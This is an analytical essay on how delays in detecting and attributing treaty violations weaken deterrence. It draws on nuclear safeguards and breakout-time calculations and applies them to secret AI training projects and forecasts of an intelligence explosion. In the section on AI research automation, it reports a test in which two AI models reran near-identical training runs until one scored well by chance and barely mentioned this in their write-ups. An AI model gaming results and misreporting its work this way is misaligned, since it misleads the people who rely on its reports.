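# Attribution delay and deterrence: when punishment would come too late to stop a bid for decisive advantage

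## Why the timing of punishment matters for deterrence

Attribution delay is the time between a forbidden act and the point when whoever threatened to punish it is confident enough about who committed it to act. The delay matters because deterrence works by convincing a would-be offender that the act will bring them more harm than gain. An offender who expects the penalty years from now, or expects to be out of reach by then, has less reason to hold back. Strategists have worried about this since the 1950s, mostly in connection with nuclear weapons and arms-control treaties. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry because some researchers think a state or company could use it to build an overwhelming lead quickly and in secret.

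### Punishment, denial and the need for a culprit

The usual terms for the two ways of deterring, deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial, go back to Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Punishment means threatening to penalize an act afterwards, whether or not it succeeds, and denial means making the act unlikely to succeed. A shop that counts on the police to catch burglars relies on punishment, while a shop that leaves no cash in the building overnight relies on denial.

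Deterrence by denial can work even when the offender is unknown. An empty till frustrates any burglar, and a state that wants to sabotage a forbidden AI project needs to know where the data centre is more than who owns it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes making such sabotage a standing threat between the great powers, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Punishment, however, has to be directed at someone. If the wrong party is punished, the guilty one goes free and the innocent learn that following the rules does not protect them.

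Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only noisy evidence of what they do. The defender can mistakenly conclude that an attack happened, miss a real one, or blame the wrong attacker. The United States made the third mistake in 1998. It was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq when the Defense Department discovered intrusions into its computer networks, coming from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

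The model's less obvious result is that a state can cheat more safely when other states become more likely to cheat. Suppose that states A and B are equally likely to cheat on an agreement, and that a punisher finds a secret project with no clue to its owner. The punisher would put the probability that A is responsible at 50%. If B becomes three times as likely to cheat as A, that probability falls to 25%. A punisher who acts at 40% confidence would have acted against A before but now will not, even though nothing about A has changed. Baliga and colleagues show that this effect pushes all the potential attackers towards aggression together.

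### The four stages of response time

Finding the name is only part of the wait. Response time is the whole time from the violation until punishment takes effect, and it has four stages:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection means learning that a violation has happened or is under way. It can take a long time even when the damage is visible. During the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, centrifuges malfunctioned for more than a year, and the Iranians blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually discovered the computer worm that was causing the malfunctions. Nobody can predict the day of such a discovery, so it helps to use a rate of arrival, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding a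 project each month, there is still a 28% chance that they will have found nothing after a year.

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a violation with enough confidence to act. Attribution delay is the time from the violation until attribution is complete, so it includes the time taken to detect the violation. After that, someone still has to decide on a response, which often requires the agreement of allies or a council, and then the response has to be carried out.

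The decision to punish and its execution get less attention than they deserve, as Fred Iklé complained early on. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the central warning of Iklé's 1961 article, which took the argument further by saying that even a very good inspection system will not stop a government that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A violator who discourages the reaction delays the decision to punish, perhaps without much effort, since Iklé expected injured governments to have long-term policies that they would rather not jeopardise over an evasion already accomplished. A violator who circumvents or absorbs the reaction makes the punishment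 itself less effective.

Whether punishment comes in time depends on all four stages. Suppose detection takes five months, attribution three, decision one and execution two, for a total of eleven months. If the violator needs nine months to get out of reach, the punisher correctly identifies it one month before that point but can't carry out the punishment until two months after.

### Weakened punishment and impossible punishment

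Delay can make a threat less effective in two ways. One is by weakening the punishment. If a group of cement makers secretly fixes prices, the authorities might need six years to uncover the cartel, prove who belonged to it and win in court. Meanwhile, the members collect the extra profit and invest it, and some of the managers who made the decision retire before the fine arrives. A fine six years away therefore deters them less than the same fine next month would. But the companies will still have assets that the court can seize, so legislators can make up for the delay, at least in part, by raising the fine.

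Suppose a state secretly builds the means to disarm its rivals. The rivals notice that something is wrong and suspect three governments, but they are still arguing about which one is responsible when the state disables their forces. They get proof a week later, when they can no longer impose any penalty. A state that foresaw this would have nothing to fear from the threat of punishment, however severe.

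In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) insisted that deterring a nuclear attack means being able to strike back in spite of it. The retaliating force must survive the attack, its commanders must make and communicate a decision, and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to make aggression a folly, but he had counted the weapons that exist before an attack rather than those that would survive it. Wohlstetter reckoned that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million.

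One response to a treaty violation that Iklé considered was restoration, in which the injured party rearms until the military balance is back where it would have been without the treaty. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, since a violator who gets caught merely ends up even. Restoration also works only if the injured party can still catch up; otherwise the violator keeps the gain.

A lead may remove some punishments and leave others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would also upset the nuclear balance. A nuclear-armed rival could still threaten to punish a state with subnuclear dominance, but only with nuclear retaliation, a threat so extreme that the state might not believe it.

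### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for a lead that puts its holder beyond punishment is decisive strategic advantage. Such a lead is so large that no rival or coalition can prevent its holder from getting its way. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the holder as able to neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss or risk. This description is more useful for deterrence, because others can still punish a state that could win only by suffering a devastating counterblow.

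Time to advantage is the time from the violation until the violator holds such a lead. The violator may never gain one. In a guest note to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread before a small group can dominate with them. He estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Disabling other countries' armed forces might take much less than out-producing everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that the advantage is relative, because an AI system that would overwhelm rivals equipped with today's AI might not overwhelm rivals who are only slightly behind. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces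 even against a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report his view alongside more worried ones in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

If the doubters are right, delay weakens punishment but never prevents it. Deterrence could still fail, because it depends on what the violator believes. A government convinced that it will be untouchable within a year will not be deterred by the threat of sanctions in eighteen months, even if it is wrong about the year.

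### Why AI raises the problem

A hidden AI project may be able to speed itself up. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce better AI systems, which do the research faster still. Better software can speed up the research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the possible scale with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

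Companies use their newest systems internally first, so Chan and colleagues expect that much of the automation could happen out of outsiders' sight. They also warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. But they acknowledge that experiments and supply chains take time however capable the AI is, and that rivals may pick up the technology before the leader can exploit it. Because of these uncertainties, forecasts of AI progress differ a great deal. Still, a violator that mainly needs better software leaves fewer traces than one that must build and test missiles.

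Ownership is also harder to establish for a computing cluster than for a missile, which shows where it came from. The cluster may belong to a ministry, a company, or a company working secretly for a ministry, possibly one in another country. Bostrom judged, in Grace's summary, that authorities might easily monitor very large projects but would struggle to trace small ones designed to be secret from the start. AI may therefore leave the punisher with more work to do before the deadline and less time to do it.

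### A secret training project

One example is a party that cheats on an agreement to limit AI training. No such agreement is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is a small diplomatic step, still far from a limit on training.

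The draft sets a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover models that already exist. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

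In practice, an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need about a month. A serious violator therefore has to gather far more chips than the draft allows, so exceeding the limit can serve as a red line, an observable act that the parties declare will trigger a response.

Suppose that one party secretly continues prohibited AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats this as a problem that needs its own methods of detection. The party buys several thousand chips through resellers and installs them in a third country, in a building owned by a holding company. Another party's intelligence service later notices that the building uses a surprising amount of electricity. Two governments and three companies have the money and engineers to run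 such a project, and all five deny responsibility.

The violation began when the unmonitored chips in that building first exceeded the limit of sixteen, well before the training run and longer still before anyone looked at the electricity figures. Response time and time to advantage both count from that day. The threat of punishment can deter the project only if

response time < time to advantage

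Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem with breakout time, the time a state needs to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb once it decides to. They can at least estimate breakout time from quantities of uranium and numbers of centrifuges. For the secret training project, both the time needed to finish it and the time others need to attribute and punish it are uncertain, and a party considering cheating will make its own estimate of each.

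## How nuclear inspectors set a deadline for detection

Nuclear inspectors set their deadline for detecting a violation by estimating how quickly a violator could exploit it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its staff estimate how long a state would need to turn material from a reactor or laboratory into parts for a bomb, and they time their inspections to match. No other inspectorate has a more developed procedure for setting deadlines this way.

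### From a bomb's worth of material to an inspection timetable

The procedure starts with a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The quantities allow for material lost in manufacturing.

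The IAEA then estimates conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal components of a bomb. It assumes that the violator has all the necessary plants, has tested the processes, and has the rest of the bomb ready. The estimate leaves out the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the bomb.

In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA held that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time, and it set three goals:

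| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes natural, 20 tonnes depleted) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
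| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel gets a longer deadline than pure plutonium because a violator must first separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, gets an even longer one because it needs further enrichment.

The goals are more lenient than the principle behind them. Two of them match the longest conversion times in their ranges, and the one-month goal exceeds the longest in its range. A violator with plutonium metal could have bomb parts in ten days, while inspectors who found out after four weeks would still meet their goal. The assumption that everything else is ready partly offsets this, since few violators would be so well prepared. The IAEA also accepted longer detection times in states where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Its 2022 glossary keeps the same quantities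 and conversion times but puts more weight on targets tailored to each state.

A detection deadline means little without a probability of meeting it. In 2001 the IAEA planned its sampling for either a high (90%) or a low (20%) chance of detecting a diversion. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because someone has to investigate every alarm. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the IAEA follows up an odd result. It first asks the state for an explanation. It may then repeat its measurements, sometimes with a production line shut down for a recount, or ask to see places that its inspectors would not normally enter. A violator can use the time these steps take.

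Inspectors can usually attribute a diversion almost as soon as they detect it, because if plutonium goes missing from a declared plant, they know whose plant it is. But the detection goals don't reserve any time for deciding on a punishment and carrying it out. If a state takes three months to make bomb parts from spent fuel, and inspectors notice the diversion on the last day of their three-month goal, other governments start discussing a response on the day the parts are ready. The IAEA expects the "risk of early detection" to deter states, though it considers the strength of that effect essentially impossible to quantify.

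### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time is a similar estimate for enrichment plants. A centrifuge plant takes in uranium, the feed, and splits it into a product richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, that contains less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For F kilograms of feed, P of product and T of tails, with shares of uranium-235 f, p and t,

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

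where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

One significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium is 27.8 kg at 90% enrichment, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235. A plant that starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails needs about 5,350 separative work units (SWU) to make one significant quantity. Dividing that number by the plant's capacity in SWU per year gives the breakout time in years.

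The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. It let Iran run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment and keep about 200 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. If each centrifuge did 0.9 SWU a year, together they did about 4,550. The permitted stock would have saved Iran about 950 SWU, leaving 4,400, or 50 weeks' work. Iran could have shortened that by reinstalling centrifuges it had put into storage. Before the deal, US officials had estimated the breakout time at two to three months.

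The negotiators wanted a year because governments need time to act after inspectors report a violation. The deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions could take about nine weeks. If inspectors had needed two weeks to notice a breakout, sanctions would have returned in week eleven. Iran would have had the material for a bomb at about the same time if its breakout time had been two to three months. A one-year breakout time would have left other governments about nine months to pressure Iran with sanctions and, if that failed, to prepare a military strike.

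Governments might not have used those months well. Perkovich and Acton (2010), in *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification*, judged enforcement both harder and more important than verification. North Korea had tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after inspectors first found discrepancies in its declarations.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran's capacity to make weapon-grade uranium was still growing in late 2024. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% in June 2025. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities.

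By the same formula, making 27.8 kg at 90% from Iran's 60% material, with tails of 20%, takes 49 kg of feed and only 62 SWU, little more than 1% of the work needed from natural uranium. A plant with 350 advanced centrifuges, each doing about 5 SWU a year, could finish in under two weeks.

A working bomb takes longer than that, because the state still has to make the metal parts and assemble the weapon. Analysts stop counting once the state has enough material because enrichment is the last step that needs a large, recognisable plant. The enriched uranium would fill only about a litre and a half, so the state could take it almost anywhere.

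### When the starting date is unknown

At a declared plant, inspectors can detect the start of a breakout from a broken seal, a dead camera or rearranged pipework, and they count the weeks from there. If a government builds a second plant in secret, inspectors have no starting date to count from.

Suppose a secret plant needs a year to produce enough material for one bomb, and an intelligence service is equally likely to find it on any day of that year. On average the punisher will have six months left, but there is a one-in-four chance that it will have less than three. Finding the plant does not by itself reveal how long it has been operating. The punisher has to reconstruct that history from purchases, construction records or samples while the plant keeps running.

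After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large undeclared nuclear programme alongside the sites they visited. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. The agency now looks for every plausible sequence of steps by which a state could acquire enough material for a bomb. Each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the effort, but they may still not know when the first step took place.

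Iran has since become a case of both kinds. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. Both argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. As Murphy notes, the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites until the attacks, and it reported no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

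Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

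The inspectors returned to many undamaged sites later in 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). But they did not regain access to the bombed sites, and on the eve of the next war the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*. That war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. A memorandum drafted in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But in October, US Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war.

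By November the inspectors had gone a year and a half without being able to track the highly enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (AP, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran may also benefit from the uncertainty. Zamirirad (2026) describes in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* a shift from calculated latency (a visible ability to build a bomb without building one) to calculated ambiguity.

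The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need, because it lost most of its centrifuge plants, but they also made that time much harder to estimate. Without working centrifuges, Iran can't enrich the 60% material any further. If it has 350 advanced ones in a tunnel and can reach the stock, the calculation above gives less than two weeks per bomb, and nobody outside would know when enrichment had started.

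### How much verification is enough

In 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty to ban intermediate-range missiles, the veteran US arms negotiator Paul Nitze set a standard that tied detection to response. He considered verification effective if any militarily significant violation of the limits would be detected in time for a response that denied the violator the benefit. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, had defended an earlier treaty with much the same test, called "adequate verification".

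Inspectors can meet the standard without catching every violation. If the Soviet Union had hidden five missiles in a forest, the violation would have mattered politically but would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of thousands. A few hundred might have changed it, but they would have been far harder to hide.

Critics thought this too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* rejected the assumption that secret violations would bring only insignificant advantages. It argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that nothing had deterred them, and cited the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile, as one of the most serious. Weak verification can also make matters worse. A contributor to *The Foreign Service Journal* warned in 2009 that states which wrongly believe a treaty has removed a threat will neglect other defences, and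 that a party which expects to go unnoticed has a reason to cheat.

Total certainty in verification is unobtainable, according to the preface to the physicist Allan Krass's 1985 book on the subject. Someone who opposes a treaty can therefore always ask for another inspection. The preface also said that disputes over verification often conceal disputes over whether arms control is desirable at all.

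Nitze's standard is the better one for judging deterrence because it is based on whether the violator would get to keep the gain. Meeting it also depends on how difficult it is to respond, which a later Heritage Foundation paper, *Verification and the New START Treaty*, lists among the factors that determine whether verification is effective. The same inspections could therefore meet the standard for a government that can respond within a month but not for one that needs a year.

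The hard part is deciding which violations are significant. A party to the draft AI agreement that hid 17 H100 chips would be one over the limit, but it would need years to complete a prohibited training run with them, so by Nitze's standard inspectors would have a long time to find them. Several thousand chips, however, could finish such a run in days, and if the resulting system speeds up further research, the violation becomes more significant the longer it lasts. Because hidden missiles do not produce more missiles, the strict side has a better case for AI than it had for missiles, at least once a project is large enough to speed itself up.

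### What AI inspectors could borrow

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), offers AI researchers lessons from nuclear verification and warns that they often confuse two forms of it. One is the IAEA's work within a state, which checks that civilian material stays civilian. The other is arms control between states, in which the parties check that each side is keeping to the agreed limits. This can involve very intrusive inspections, as under the treaty that Nitze was defending, or only remote sensors, as with the network that monitors for nuclear tests.

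An agreement to limit AI training would need both inspection of registered sites and a way to find and attribute secret projects. Inspectors at a registered data centre would do something like the IAEA's job, since they would know the owner and could measure what the chips were doing. If a secret training project were in an unregistered building in a third country, the parties would have to find it by watching each other and then work out whose it was.

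Panda and McKeon also advise against designing verification around the worst case. Governments find it hard to dismiss worst cases when the stakes are high, but their choice of assumption can determine whether an inspection scheme looks adequate before anyone examines it. If negotiators assume that a hidden project could gain a decisive advantage two weeks after its first chips arrive, hardly any scheme will pass Nitze's test, whereas almost any will if they assume ten years. The IAEA's assumption of a fully prepared violator is also pessimistic, but it at least concerns steps that engineers understand.

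The main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and Panda and McKeon expect the same for AI. They still want the technical work done now, before a political opening appears, and they regard exact definitions as tedious but critical. This seems right for deadlines in particular, because an inspectorate has to know what it is counting before it can decide how often to count.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that a regime modelled on the IAEA could record total training compute, the type and size of each model, and whether its developer had completed safety evaluations. Mechanisms on the chips would generate the logs automatically. In *Trust but Quantify* (2026), Wan, Miars and colleagues look to past arms-control agreements for ways to measure how intensive verification is, with AI in mind. Such records could show how much checking is done, but they would not establish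 how soon inspectors must detect a violation.

To set a detection deadline for AI, inspectors would need an agreed significant quantity, and AI does not have one. The draft agreement's limit on training runs isn't a substitute, because developers have already exceeded it without gaining a decisive advantage. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA's figures were the same in 2022 as in 2001. But the computing needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve. If it fell to a third of its previous level each year, a limit set at 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 10^23 within two years to keep out the same systems.

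Software is also harder to account for than metal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists AI's intangibility among the three main objections to the comparison with the IAEA. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short, but someone can copy a trained model and leave the original in place. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them and notice when some are missing, which is one reason the draft agreement limits chips as well as training runs.

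Nobody has measured a conversion time for AI either. Engineers have separated plutonium and enriched uranium many times, so the IAEA can base its estimates on experience. Nobody has yet turned a cluster of chips into a decisive strategic advantage, so an AI inspectorate would have to base its deadline on a forecast, even though it could start counting chips and logging training runs on its first day.

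## Estimating how soon a violator could gain decisive advantage

Forecasters can divide the path to decisive advantage into steps and estimate how long each would take, as the IAEA does with a state's path to a nuclear weapon. The violator has to obtain a capable AI system, use it to automate AI research, turn the results into military, cyber or industrial power, and neutralise whatever its rivals could still use against it.

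The steps can overlap, because a project might start building weapons while its research is still speeding up. Researchers have studied the automation of AI research far more than the other steps, partly because AI companies are already attempting it. Hardly anyone has estimated how long the last two steps would take, although they could easily be the longest.

### Training, downloading or stealing a capable system

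The time needed to train a system from scratch is a matter of division:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

The largest training runs of 2025 each used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. A secret training project with 5,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would need about eight years to match one. A hundred thousand chips would do it in five months but would be far harder to hide. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then two years later the 5,000 chips could produce an equally capable system in eleven months.

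A violator in a hurry would start from a model that someone else has trained. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best one scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Theft could bring the violator closer to the frontier. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to four or five. A capable intelligence service might therefore complete the theft in weeks.

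A stolen model still needs chips to run on. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country with less computing power may be unable to compete even with the same models. Protecting the chips from missiles by putting them underground also takes time. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years. A violator who wants this protection would have to start building long before it had anything worth protecting.

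### How much AI research AI can already do

A violator that copies the best existing system only catches up with its rivals. To get ahead, it needs better systems, and having AI do the research may be the fastest way to develop them.

Tests suggest that AI cannot yet automate AI research on its own. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a human-designed technique that trains an AI system on its own earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by reusing older methods, and Fable 5 made no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups mentioned this only in passing or not at all.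 Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still could not match its results, so the models had trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

This test covered one technique, but other tests suggest the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

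METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar split between checkable work and judgement when it tested public models for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by the models were useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But METR's original measurements showed that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every four months.

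AI can speed up a company's research long before it can do all of the work. The AI company Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI was much of the reason. METR's range was wide, at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

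These findings are compatible because AI can write the code, run the experiments and optimise whatever a computer can score, while people choose the research directions and check the results. A secret project therefore still needs skilled researchers, who take time to recruit and might reveal the project.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help a doubling implies. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software, and AI researchers speed up only the software. To double the total, software would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is the result if it used to account for between half and two-thirds of progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

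research output ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the output with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required increase was four to nine times at the start and is now perhaps ten times, because the easiest improvements have been found. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

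The same formula gives a less alarming result for the secret training project. If the project had as much labour as a leading company but a hundredth of the computing power for experiments, it would progress at a tenth of the pace. It would also have less labour, since AI systems that do research need chips to run. The evidence of acceleration comes from a company with enormous computing power, and a few thousand hidden chips would not reproduce that acceleration.

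### From automated research to an intelligence explosion

Forecasts differ most over what happens once AI does nearly all the research. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate transition was more likely than a slow one.

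Those who expect a fast transition point out that a better AI researcher can be copied as soon as it exists, and that one algorithmic breakthrough could improve every copy at once. Dan Hendrycks expects automated AI research to take months and rivals to be able to detect it. Delaney argues that a transition over months to years would probably give rivals time to notice, especially while the automation was still scaling up. An unexpected jump could catch them off guard, but Delaney would find that surprising because progress has been fairly steady.

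Much of the disagreement is about diminishing returns. As software improves, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up research, but each further improvement also takes more research to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In a simple model where research speed is proportional to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter and progress accelerates if r is above 1, but they get longer if r is below 1.

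Suppose the first doubling takes a month. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, would then take:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 14.5 months | 53 months |

A modest difference in r can make an explosion take more than four years instead of finishing within a season. Nobody knows r precisely, because researchers have to infer it from past progress, when people did the research and computing power was also growing.

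The research group Forethought has built a fuller version of this model. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assume that full automation first speeds up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, that r then lies between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software eventually reaches a limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration is therefore near the top of what Davidson and Houlden expect.

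The need to run experiments could slow this down considerably. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's formula, and the number of chips is fixed, quadrupling AI labour only doubles research output. Each doubling would then take less time than the last only if r is above 2. Better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would lower that threshold somewhat. The need for experiments is a bigger concern for a violator hiding a fixed number of chips than for a company that can keep buying them.

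Recent forecasts are much shorter. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation from METR's result implies superintelligence within a year. A doubling in the pace of progress could lead there that quickly if the pace kept doubling. If a company now makes a normal year's progress in six months, and each such step doubles its pace again, the following steps take three months, then six weeks, and so on, for a total of one year. Mowshowitz cites a separate extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

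Both extrapolations assume that the recent acceleration will continue to compound. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The doubling was also measured on well-specified tasks, while tests of open-ended research show that the remaining work differs in kind. Extrapolating to superintelligence within a year is therefore possible, but it relies on data from a short period at one company.

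### The part that outsiders do not see

Some of this progress may already have happened by the time rivals learn of it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. It also reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would make the gap larger and more lasting.

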